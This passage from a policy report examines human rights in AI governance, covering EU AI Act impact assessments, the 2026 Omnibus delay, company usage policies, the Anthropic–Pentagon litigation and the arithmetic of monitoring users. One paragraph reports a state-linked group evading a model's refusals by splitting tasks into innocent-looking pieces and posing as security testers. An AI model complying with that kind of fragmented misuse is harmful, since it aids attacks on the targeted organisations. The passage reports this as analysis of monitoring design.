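The argument for HUDERIA's looseness is that more countries and companies will use a method they can adapt. There is some evidence of interest. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2025) for May lists Argentina, Canada, Israel, Japan, Mexico and the United States, as well as European countries and the EU, among the delegations that wanted to join a workshop on the COBRA questions. According to the Council of Europe, in April 2026 South Korea and Egypt stressed the importance of aligning national approaches with models such as HUDERIA, and several civil society groups said they used it or drew on it.

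As with the treaty, countries with different laws would struggle to agree on a uniform rule, such as a single threshold for intrusions on privacy. Flexibility also helps small organisations. One COBRA example is a charity with 60 employees that uses a chatbot to tell survivors of domestic violence about their rights and about shelters. The charity could not work through a 300-page framework, but it could answer the questions that matter most, such as who else might see the conversations.

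This is a good argument for letting users vary the length of the assessment and the order of its steps, but a weaker one for letting them decide whether to consult anyone, because organisations with something to hide are the most likely to skip consultation. Wide use also means less when the method varies so much. If a supplier tells the welfare agency that its software "has been through HUDERIA", the agency still has to ask which parts were completed, who did the scoring and what they found.

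Governments can keep the flexible method and still make some of the choices themselves, because the Council of Europe expressly allows domestic law or policy to define the variables in more detail. A country could require public bodies to consult the people affected and publish the results. It could also forbid an agency from launching a system until every harm with a gravity score of 4 has a working safeguard, however few people it affects.

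## The fundamental rights impact assessment in EU law

The EU has gone further than HUDERIA by making an impact assessment compulsory for some organisations. Article 27 of its AI Act requires them to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk AI system. In July 2026, EU legislators postponed the start of this duty to December 2027.

### Who has to assess

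Article 27 covers deployers, the organisations that use a system, rather than the providers that sell it. The system must be one that the Act classes as high-risk because of its use. Annex III of the Act lists these uses, which include education, employment, public benefits, policing and asylum. The amended article, reproduced in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, names three groups of deployers:

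- public bodies, such as a ministry or a city council
- private organisations that provide public services
- anyone who uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance

Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt from the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Systems for detecting financial fraud are also exempt, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but that exception is part of the rule on credit scoring. A welfare agency that uses AI to decide whether to stop someone's benefits would still have to do a FRIA.

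Most private employers do not have to do a FRIA. If a supermarket chain screens job applicants with AI, the software is normally high-risk and its provider has to manage the risks, but the supermarket does not need to do a FRIA, while a city council using the same software does. One defence of this difference is that human rights law binds public bodies directly, and discrimination law already covers the supermarket. But that reasoning would also exempt banks, which the legislators included, and a rejected applicant loses just as much at the supermarket as at the council.

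The deployer must finish the assessment before the first use and update it when the information in it changes. In "similar cases" it may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider. The article does not define "similar". An asylum office that borrowed another office's assessment could easily miss that its own applicants speak different languages.

### What the assessment has to contain

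Suppose a bank wants an AI model to score applications for personal loans. Article 27 requires six elements:

| Element | What the bank might write |
|---|---|
| How it will use the system | The model scores each application and a loan officer decides |
| For how long and how often | Three years, with 50,000 applications a year |
| Who is likely to be affected | Applicants, including recent immigrants with short credit histories |
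| The specific risks of harm to them | The model may reject immigrants who would have repaid |
| Human oversight | The officer can override the score |
| What it will do if the harm occurs, including internal governance and complaints | A named manager reviews complaints and can reverse a rejection |

For the fourth element, the bank has to take into account the information that the provider must supply under Article 13, including the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Suppose the provider reports that the model rejects 8% of all applicants who would have repaid, but 30% of recent immigrants who would have repaid. If 1,200 recent immigrants who would repay apply each year, the bank can expect the model to wrongly reject 360 of them. The officer will reverse some of these rejections, but only when she has evidence that the model lacked, such as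 a credit record from abroad.

The bank could fill in all six elements honestly and still use the AI system. Article 27 does not require it to explain why the harm is justified or to consider doing without AI, and no result would require it to stop. Discrimination law might still stop it, but usually only after a complaint or a court case. Article 27 also does not require the bank to consult anyone, though a recital, which explains the Act but creates no duties, encourages deployers to involve the people affected.

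The sixth element is also weaker than it looks, because it covers what the deployer will do only once a risk has materialised, such as after the bank has refused the immigrant's loan. HUDERIA gives priority to avoiding harm, whereas the only compulsory element of a FRIA that deals with prevention is human oversight.

After the assessment, the deployer must send the results on an official template to the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises AI systems under the Act. The Act allows exemptions from this duty in some exceptional cases. Article 27 does not require the authority to approve the assessment or the deployer to wait for a reply.

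Public authorities must also publish a summary of the assessment in an EU database, except in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. A lawyer for the asylum applicant whose file was mistranslated therefore could not look up the asylum office's summary there.

Some deployers may not know where to send their assessment results. Member states had until August 2025 to appoint the authorities that receive them, but several still had not done so in summer 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

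### The provider's assessment and the data protection assessment

Two other assessments often cover the same system:

| | Provider's risk management (Article 9) | Data protection impact assessment | FRIA (Article 27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | The provider | The organisation responsible for the personal data | Certain deployers |
| When | Throughout the system's life | Before high-risk processing of personal data | Before first use, with updates |
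| What it covers | Foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including from foreseeable misuse | Risks to the people whose data the organisation processes | Risks to everyone a particular use may affect, across all fundamental rights |

The provider knows the model but has limited knowledge of where its customers will use it. The vendor of the credit model can measure error rates but cannot know how many recent immigrants apply to this bank or whether the bank's loan officers ever override a score. The bank knows both but depends on the vendor for the error rates. As FRA suggests, the FRIA should include checking whether the provider has supplied all the required information.

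Most providers of Annex III systems will check their own compliance. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing technical standards for risk management, and providers who follow them will be presumed to comply with the Act. Protection of rights at this stage therefore depends heavily on what engineers and companies write into those standards.

A data protection assessment can miss people harmed in ways that have little to do with data. One system in FRA's study estimates whether a complaint to the police is false. According to one expert, the police force using it did no assessment because it believed that the system processed no personal data. Another expert thought that the system did process personal data. Either way, a burglary victim whom the police wrongly disbelieve is harmed, and a FRIA should cover that harm.

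In 2026, the EU changed how the FRIA relates to the data protection assessment. Under the old text, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* reproduces, the FRIA "shall complement" a data protection assessment that already met some of the same obligations. Deployers may now refer to sections of the data protection assessment or copy them into the FRIA. This sensibly avoids writing the same description twice, and FRA had recommended something similar, but it also makes it easier for an organisation to submit its data protection assessment under a new title, with a few lines added on everything else.

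### The filter

A provider can avoid most of these duties, for itself and its customers, by deciding that its system is not high-risk after all. Article 6(3) of the Act allows this for systems that fall under Annex III but do not pose a significant risk of harm, for example because they do not materially influence decisions. This exception is known as the filter. The provider must show that the system does at least one of the following:

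- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of something a person has already done
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing human judgement unless a person properly reviews the result
- performs a preparatory task

A system that profiles people, meaning it uses their personal data to evaluate or predict things about them, is always high-risk. The bank's credit model therefore could not pass through the filter.

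The translation software in the asylum office might not count as high-risk, because its vendor could argue that translating a statement only prepares for the official's decision. If the vendor is right, it has no Article 9 duty and the office has no Article 27 duty, even if the software leaves out a death threat. FRA gives a similar example of a system that helps to determine an asylum seeker's country of origin from the way she speaks. An expert it interviewed said that if such a system fails to recognise a dialect, officials will presume that the applicant is lying.

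The EU needs some filter, because without one a benefits office might have to fully assess software that only renames scanned files. But the filter's four conditions describe the system's task, and even a small task can decide a case if nobody checks the result. FRA therefore wants the Commission to interpret the conditions narrowly and to delete any that providers abuse. The European Parliament's legal service also raised concerns about the filter in 2023, before the Act became law.

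Interviews for the study suggest that providers will use the filter inconsistently. People who worked with the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk. One provider said its software for assessing young children's reading performed a narrow procedural task because it was a small part of a larger system. Others relied on the fact that a person makes the final decision, although one interviewee in public benefits admitted that the person might just press a button and accept the AI's suggestion.

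A provider that uses the filter must document its reasoning and register the system in the EU database. In law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, the entry is not public and the provider does not have to state which condition it relied on. In July 2026, legislators removed two items from the entry for all filtered systems, apparently including the short summary of the provider's reasons. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), justifies this on the ground that such systems do not pose a significant risk. This is circular, because one purpose of registration is to let others check whether the provider was right about the risk. National authorities can still ask for the full reasoning, but a journalist or a claimant's lawyer would first have to persuade them to ask.

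The Commission had until February 2026 to issue guidelines on which systems are high-risk. It published a draft in May and took comments until 23 July.

### The delay to 2027

The law that shortened the register is known as the AI Omnibus, and its main effect was to postpone the rules for high-risk systems:

| Type of system | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as credit scoring, benefits and asylum | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
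| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities that are on the market before the rules apply | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |
| Other high-risk systems already on the market by then | Only after a significant change in design | Only after a significant change in design |

Article 27 applies only to Annex III uses, so December 2027 is the date that matters for new systems. The exemption in the last row could matter just as much. The European Parliament and Council explain that once a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a system, later units of the same model are also exempt if the design stays the same. If the vendor first sells its credit model in November 2027, it seems that a bank could buy an unchanged copy in 2029 and never have to do a FRIA. A welfare agency in the same position would have until August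 2030 to do one.

The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025 to reduce administrative burdens and give organisations more time. The legislators delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their supervisory authorities. They thought the added costs of applying the rules on the original date would outweigh the benefits. They also said that the changes would not lower the protection of fundamental rights.

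Critics had worried about that well before the proposal. In July 2025 the digital rights network EDRi published an open letter asking the Commission to defend the Act against pressure to simplify it. FRA reports that civil society groups feared weaker protection and wanted the EU to focus on implementing the law properly. Its director, Sirpa Rautio, wrote after the Commission's proposal that changes to the Act should not jeopardise fundamental rights, and that organisations should start preparing whether or not the dates changed.

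The legislators' reasons for the delay are fairly convincing for providers, who would otherwise have had to build and test products against standards that did not exist. They are less convincing for deployers, because a welfare agency does not need a technical standard to find out what happens to a family whose benefits it wrongly stops. The agency does need information on error rates, which the provider does not have to supply until the same date, but it could start with the people affected and add the figures later. The delay also affects the Council of Europe treaty, because the EU has chosen to apply it to companies through the AI Act.

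The Omnibus strengthened protection in other areas. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. If a system is not intended for this, selling it is banned only if such output is reasonably foreseeable and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

A new Article 4a should also help with the FRIA itself. To find out whether its model treats ethnic groups differently, the bank may need data on ethnicity, which data protection law restricts. The article lets deployers use such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and no other data would do. They must protect the data and delete it afterwards. The article does not oblige anyone to look for bias.

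### How organisations assess their systems now

FRA's December 2025 study is useful evidence of how much preparation organisations need. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, its researchers interviewed 38 people about AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. Eleven worked for providers, ten for deployers and five for organisations that were both, while the other 12 were experts, such as academics and staff of human rights bodies. The systems were in use or under development in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The researchers also spoke to 18 members of the public.

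None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. Most looked at data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks. Some also checked for bias, and awareness of discrimination had grown since the agency's similar study in 2020. One education company used a structured method to analyse risks, but the researchers did not find a systematic assessment of rights there either.

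The interviewees often overlooked the right most closely related to their work. Nobody from a provider or deployer in education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in employment mentioned the right to work. The same was true of the presumption of innocence in law enforcement and the right to social security in public benefits. A company that makes dialect-recognition software for asylum cases saw no risk to the right to asylum, although its representative later said the results might influence the asylum decision.

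One deployer used a system to predict whether prisoners would reoffend or become violent. The deployer said two technical audits had found no bias, but an expert told the researchers that the system appeared to give Roma prisoners higher risk scores. The study does not resolve this disagreement, and readers cannot identify the system to check because the interviews were anonymous.

The study interviewed only 26 people from providers and deployers, three of them in law enforcement, so it cannot show how common these gaps are across the EU, as FRA acknowledges. FRA had trouble finding people willing to talk, and those who agreed may have been more confident about their systems than those who refused. The interviews took place before the duties applied and before any official guidance on them existed, so they are not evidence that anyone broke the law, but they do show that organisations working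 with sensitive systems were not doing this work voluntarily.

### The missing template and other methods

Many interviewees wanted a template or checklist. One, from an asylum authority, asked for something practical rather than a vague reminder that "confirmation bias is bad". Article 27 requires the European Commission's AI Office to develop a questionnaire template, which it was working on with FRA's help in December 2025. The Omnibus kept this task, added the option of cross-references to data protection assessments, and set no deadline. There was still no sign of a finished template in early December 2026.

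Deployers can choose from several unofficial methods. The Dutch government and the Catalan data protection authority have each published one. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights offer a five-phase guide, and FRIAct combines a questionnaire with a scoring matrix. In a pilot of the Dutch method, however, some government organisations lacked the expertise to use it.

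The methods differ in how they choose which rights to examine. An assessment company that FRA interviewed has a questionnaire covering 50 rights, but it first asks what the system does and where, then excludes the rights that seem irrelevant. This saves a lot of time, but it is risky if the client makes the selection alone, since the study's interviewees in the employment field might well have excluded the right to work.

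They also differ in how they turn the findings into a result. Suppose the bank rates three rights from 1 to 4 for likelihood and severity. These scores are illustrative:

| Right | Likelihood | Severity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Data protection | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Effective remedy | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The average is 6 out of a possible 16, which looks moderate. The bank could lower it further by adding rights that the model hardly affects. Mantelero's method does not average across rights, so it would still show the serious risk of discrimination.

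Even then, the bank would know only that the risk was serious. FRA's outline for an assessment ends with two questions that Article 27 leaves out: whether the interference with rights is necessary, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk, compared with ways of reaching the same goal without AI. These questions are close to the limitation test in human rights law.

These questions could change the result for the bank. If 2,000 of its 50,000 applicants are recent immigrants, loan officers could assess those applications without the model. At half an hour each, this would take 1,000 hours a year, less than one full-time job. The bank would find it hard to argue that wrongly rejecting 360 people a year was necessary to save so little work.

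## Rights in decisions to release, sell and monitor models

After testing, a developer still makes several decisions that affect people's rights. It can delay a release, refuse a customer, write limits into a contract, or monitor how people use the model and cut off some users. A bank that buys a credit model has much less power, because it can usually only complain to the vendor or stop using the product.

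### The UN guidance on generative AI

B-Tech, a project of the UN human rights office, applies the UN Guiding Principles to technology companies. In November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, it published guidance on generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content). The guidance includes a list of harms grouped by the right they affect, such as privacy, equality, free expression, political participation, work and children's rights.

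Sorting harms by the human right they affect can change what a developer notices. Suppose someone uses a model to make a fake sexual image of a town councillor. A developer that files this under "unsafe content" has recorded one bad image, while one using the catalogue would record harm to her privacy and might also ask whether such images drive women out of politics.

A developer that follows the Guiding Principles would consider all human rights, not just those its tests cover, before a release or an important sale. It would also find out what its customers intend to do and use contracts or control over access to influence them. The guidance does not specify any finding that must stop a release.

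### What five companies publish

Google, Microsoft and Meta have human rights policies that cite the Guiding Principles. Anthropic and OpenAI are younger and rely mainly on safety frameworks and usage policies, which restrict what customers may do with a model. The usage rules in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and companies revise them often.

| Company | Human rights policy and assessments | Surveillance and policing | Elections |
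|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mainly a usage policy and research on societal impacts | Bans tracking people without consent and predictive policing | Bans deceptive content and voter targeting |
| OpenAI | Mainly a usage policy and safety frameworks | Bans live biometric identification in public for policing, and predicting crime from profiling alone | Bans campaigning and election interference |
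| Google | Policy; outside assessment of a face-recognition product | Bans monitoring people without consent | Bans misleading claims about democratic processes |
| Microsoft | Policy and regular reports | Bars US police from using its OpenAI service for face recognition | Bans deceptive content about elections |
| Meta | Policy, regular reports and several country assessments | Llama licence bans handling sensitive personal data without a legal right | General ban on disinformation |

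None of the five companies' safety frameworks lists surveillance as a risk domain, but four of the companies restrict it in their usage rules. A usage rule is weaker than a threshold in a safety framework because it leaves the model unchanged and works only if the company notices a violation and acts on it. Meta can do neither once a customer has downloaded an openly available Llama model and runs it on their own computers.

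Companies also tend to loosen their rules for governments. OpenAI's policy allows national security uses that the company has reviewed and approved. Meta's licence bans military use, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for American national security agencies. In February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to build weapons or surveillance tools that violate international norms, and promised oversight and due diligence in line with human rights principles.

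Most published impact assessments concern older products. The consultancy BSR assessed Google's tool for recognising celebrities' faces in 2019, before the company sold it widely, and Google limited the tool to approved customers. This is roughly the process B-Tech has in mind. BSR's 2018 report for Facebook, now Meta, on Myanmar came only after people had used the platform to incite violence there. No full human rights impact assessment of a frontier model seems to be public.

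Microsoft probably has the clearest internal checkpoint for human rights. Its responsible AI rules require extra review of any use that could restrict people's human rights, deny them an important service or cause serious injury. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often these reviews have stopped a sale.

### The G7 code and the OECD reports

In October 2023 the G7 governments issued a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through the Hiroshima AI Process. The code lists eleven actions, from testing before release to labelling AI-generated content. It is voluntary, like the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies signed seven months later in Seoul, but it has much more on human rights.

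Under the G7 code, companies should not develop or deploy systems that pose substantial risks to human rights. This rule gives developers a human rights reason not to release a model, which the Seoul commitments do not. But the G7 put it in the introduction rather than among the eleven actions, and did not define "substantial". Under the code, companies should also act in line with frameworks such as the Guiding Principles, and their public reports on important new models should cover risks such as discrimination and threats to privacy.

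The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, opened a reporting system for the code in February 2025. Companies answer a seven-part questionnaire on subjects such as identifying risks, securing models and handling incidents. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first to report that spring. Meta was not among the thirteen companies that initially pledged to take part.

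Companies' reports to the OECD help readers compare procedures but contain little about rights. The large developers mostly describe safety frameworks, usage policies and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. A company can complete the questionnaire without naming a right it assessed, a group it consulted or a product it withheld, and the OECD does not audit the answers. The reports would be much more useful if the OECD also asked companies which releases or sales they had refused or changed in the past year because of a risk to human rights.

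### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the company won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for military customers were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

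Pete Hegseth, who heads what the administration now calls the Department of War, wanted such limits removed. In a January 2026 memo, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every AI contract within 180 days and told them to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

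In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, the company's chief executive argued that the law on surveillance had not caught up with AI (Amodei, 2026). The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a powerful model could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. On weapons, he argued that today's models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human. He did not oppose such weapons in principle, and wrote that they might one day be critical to national defence.

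Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, the Associated Press reported. The department objected to a supplier setting the limits. *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense* (Salcedo, 2026) quotes Parnell as writing that it would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". Anthropic replied that its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use and that it had never wanted a role in operational decisions.

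On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal supply chain risk designations followed in early March, under two laws.

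Anthropic challenged them in two courts, with opposite results:

| | District court, San Francisco, 27 August | Appeals court, Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Mostly for Anthropic | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Meaning of "supply chain risk" | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive |
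| Reason for the government's action | Retaliation for public criticism | Refusal of an essential contract term |
| Effect | Struck down one designation, the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott | Left the other designation in force |

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. She noted that officials kept negotiating after the designation, with one writing "we are very close here", and that agencies later discussed working with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos. This made it hard to believe that the government saw the company as a saboteur.

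Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority of the appeals court in Washington accepted the Pentagon's concern that overly constrained models might shut down during military operations. Anthropic had replied that it has no remote "kill switch". But the company shapes how each new version behaves, and the judges noted that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law to cover deceptive sabotage, not a contractor's open enforcement of restrictions, and warned that the next supplier would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

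On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, but the court had not decided by late November.

### What the contract limits protect

Neither court ruled on whether the two disputed uses would violate anyone's human rights. The rights that Judge Lin upheld were Anthropic's own.

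Surveillance is the clearest case in which complying with national law is not enough, because Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary as well as unlawful interference with privacy. When the United States ratified the covenant, it declared that the articles on rights are not enforceable in American courts without further legislation. A Pentagon lawyer who checks a project against domestic law could therefore approve a search of purchased location records without applying the limitation test.

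OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon just after the ban on Anthropic. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions as OpenAI's three red lines. The contract still allows use for "all lawful purposes". On 2 March the parties added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including through commercially bought data, which dealt with Amodei's main example.

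Both companies' surveillance limits protect only Americans or people in the United States, and Amodei expressly supports lawful foreign intelligence work. A shopkeeper in Nairobi has the same human right to privacy as one in Ohio, although governments disagree about which state owes her a duty. Neither contract term would stop an agency from using AI to go through the Nairobi shopkeeper's messages. The companies were defending American civil liberties, which are important but narrower than human rights.

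The limit on weapons protects people everywhere, but Anthropic's version is based mostly on how reliable models are, so it could lapse as they improve. The UN Human Rights Committee sets a different condition in its comment on the right to life, which says that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons until someone has established that their use conforms with that right. A more accurate model would help to meet this condition, but the state would still have to show who can halt an attack and who is accountable for a wrongful death.

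Enforcement is another weakness. Judge Lin found that Anthropic's military restrictions were purely contractual, and that the company could not see how the department used Claude. OpenAI has kept more control, at least in theory, because its models run only in the cloud, it operates its own safety systems, and staff with security clearance take part. The public cannot check any of this, as The Intercept (2026) complained.

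Google's April 2026 classified deal with the Pentagon allows "any lawful government purpose", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reports that the parties agreed Google's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but that Google has no veto. In February, Google had left a $100 million Pentagon drone-swarm contest after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web. A company can enforce a refusal to build a specific weapon more easily than a limit on the use of a general-purpose model, because the refusal does not require it to monitor the customer.

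Microsoft's experience with Israel suggests how a company can find out about misuse without reading its customers' files. In September 2025 it cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit after The Guardian reported that the unit stored a huge number of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's privacy commitments kept it from reading the unit's files, so it relied on its own business records and on journalism that depended on a leak.

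### What the safety agreements would have required

The AI safety agreements would have required almost nothing of either side in the Anthropic dispute. The Bletchley Declaration gives no guidance on what a state should do when it buys a model. Resolution 78/265, the Global Digital Compact and the Paris statement cover only non-military AI. The Council of Europe treaty excludes defence, and the United States has not ratified it.

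The Frontier AI Safety Commitments apply to Anthropic but let it choose its own thresholds. The company could have treated mass surveillance as an intolerable deployment, and the commitments would have supported its refusal to allow it. They contain no provision on governments that punish a company for keeping to its own limits. The Hiroshima code's rule on substantial risks to human rights supports a refusal more directly, but it is also voluntary.

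The Guiding Principles, which are older than all of these, fit the dispute best. Under them, a state should promote respect for human rights among the companies it does business with, including through its contracts. A company facing conflicting demands should look for ways to honour internationally recognised rights. On that reading, a government that wanted to follow them would have asked its other suppliers for similar limits.

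The Pentagon reasonably replies that elected officials answer to voters and courts while a chief executive does not. A company with the power to insist on privacy could also use it to insist on something worse, and the military cannot plan around each supplier's moral objections. This is a strong argument for having legislators set the limits, since a law would bind every supplier and survive a change of management. It does little to justify the penalties, because the department could have bought from someone else, as Judge Lin said it was free to do, and Amodei had offered to help with the transition.

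### Monitoring users

Developers generally watch their ordinary customers more closely than they watch intelligence agencies. Safeguards on the commercial version of Claude can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The version for national security customers only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see.

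Companies monitor users because a model's refusals do not stop everyone. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had broken their work into innocent-looking pieces and pretended to be security testers. Checking each request separately could easily miss this, but monitoring the whole account had a better chance of catching it.

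Because dangerous users are rare, even an accurate detector can flag mostly harmless people. Suppose 100 of a service's 100 million users are planning a serious attack, and a detector catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 99 dangerous users and about 100,000 harmless ones, so roughly one flag in a thousand is correct.

In general, suppose a share *p* of users is dangerous, and the detector catches a share *s* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others. The share of flags that are correct is then *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). Here *p* is one in a million, so for half the flags to be correct, *f* would also have to fall to about one in a million, a thousandth of the rate in the example.

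A detector that checks every conversation separately wrongly flags more people. If each user has 100 conversations a year and the errors are independent, a 0.1% error rate would flag about 9.5% of harmless users, or 9.5 million people, at least once a year. In practice, errors cluster, because the same crime novelist will probably set off the detector repeatedly. That reduces the number of people affected but concentrates the scrutiny on novelists, biologists, journalists and others who write about dangerous subjects for good reasons.

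Human review helps considerably. Suppose reviewers dismiss 99% of the false flags and keep 90% of the true ones:

| Stage | Dangerous users | Harmless users | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service | 100 | 99,999,900 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the detector | 99 | About 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Kept after human review | 89 | About 1,000 | 8% |

At ten minutes a case, the review would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly ten full-time staff for a year. A large developer can afford that. But strangers would read the private conversations of 100,000 harmless people. If the company then reported everyone the review hadn't cleared, the police would receive the names of about eleven harmless people for each dangerous one.

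### Company practice on reporting to the police

In August 2025 OpenAI said that it sends conversations about plans to harm other people to a small team of reviewers, who can ban the account. If they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company may tell the police. At the time, it did not report users who were at risk of harming only themselves, out of respect for their privacy.

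A case in Canada soon tested this rule. In mid-2025 OpenAI banned the account of a person who carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Staff considered telling the police but decided that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent enough threat. After the shooting, OpenAI broadened its criteria for contacting the police.

That response is understandable, but one terrible missed case is a poor basis for setting a threshold. Public pressure pushes companies towards reporting more, because the public hears about an attacker whom a company did not report but is unlikely to hear about a harmless person whom the police questioned over a short story. Companies could balance this by publishing how many accounts they flag, review and report, and how many of the reports turn out to be wrong.

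American law leaves most of these choices to the company. A provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to a national clearing house, but has no general duty to search for such material. It may also disclose a conversation if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves danger of death or serious injury.

Stored conversations that have been flagged can become a target for hackers or for a government looking for critics. Under its 2025 privacy terms, Anthropic could keep content for up to two years if it was flagged as violating the usage policy, and could keep the related safety scores for up to seven. Keeping records for a long time helps to catch someone who returns under another name, but it is harder to justify when a reviewer has already cleared the conversation.

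### The limitation test

The limitation test applies directly when a government orders a company to scan conversations or when the police collect the results. When a company chooses to monitor its users, the test is still a good guide to whether it respects their privacy.

Monitoring needs a basis in law, and a company's terms of service are not a law. A state that wants developers to scan conversations needs clear legislation on what they may look for and who may see the results. An official's quiet request to a company for the names of suspicious users does not meet this condition.

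Preventing mass killing is clearly a legitimate aim, but preventing "misuse" in general is not, because a company might use that word for anything from making a biological weapon to writing a rude joke about a president.

To show that monitoring is necessary, the state or company has to consider whether something less intrusive would work. A model can refuse to help with a pathogen without anyone reading the conversation, and a developer can check the identity of people who want advanced help with biology. The spying campaign suggests that refusals alone are not enough against skilled attackers. This supports monitoring for cyberattacks and weapons, but not for every breach of a usage policy.

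Whether monitoring is proportionate depends mostly on what happens after a conversation is first flagged. An automatic score that the company deletes the next day is a small intrusion, a stranger reading the conversation is a larger one, and a police visit is larger still. The European Court of Human Rights reasoned similarly about bulk interception in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021). It accepted such programmes in principle, but required independent authorisation at the start and stronger safeguards as the process moves from collecting messages to examining them.

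The safety argument for monitoring is strongest for the rarest and worst dangers. If even one of the 99 dangerous users would otherwise have started an epidemic, most people would probably accept reviewers reading 100,000 conversations to find that user. The state's duty to protect life supports this view. The same 100,000 intrusions would be very hard to defend if the detector looked for minor drug offences.

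Monitoring raises privacy concerns beyond false flags. People ask models about illness, debt, sex and legal troubles, and some will stop if they think a stranger may read the answers. An asylum seeker who uses a model to prepare her statement may have to describe torture, weapons and threats to kill, and a detector could easily mistake her account for a plan for violence. If the company passes her conversation to the police, and they share it with the country she fled, the monitoring could endanger her life.

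These arguments support narrow monitoring. A developer could restrict human review to a short list of severe dangers, delete cleared flags within weeks, and go to the police only when a reviewer finds a credible threat to someone's life. It should also require a court order before giving a government anything else, and refuse to hand over lists of users flagged for their political views.

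## Complaints, courts and remedies

None of the summit declarations names a court or an official who will hear complaints. Resolution 78/265 and the Global Digital Compact mention redress but leave each state to provide it. A person harmed by an AI system therefore has to use other legal routes, such as appealing the decision, claiming discrimination or complaining about the use of their data. Some companies also run their own complaint channels, but they decide what those channels can do.

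### From suspicion to redress

Suppose the asylum applicant said in Tigrinya that she had received a death threat, the translation software left this out, and the office refused her application. She has to find out that AI played a part, get an explanation, prove that she was harmed and what caused it, find a body with the power to act, and obtain a remedy in time for it to help her.

A person may never learn that software helped decide her case. Article 26(11) of the AI Act will require deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. The 2026 amendments gave deployers a grace period for this duty, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026). The duty will not apply if the vendor has used the Act's exemption to declare its tool not high-risk.

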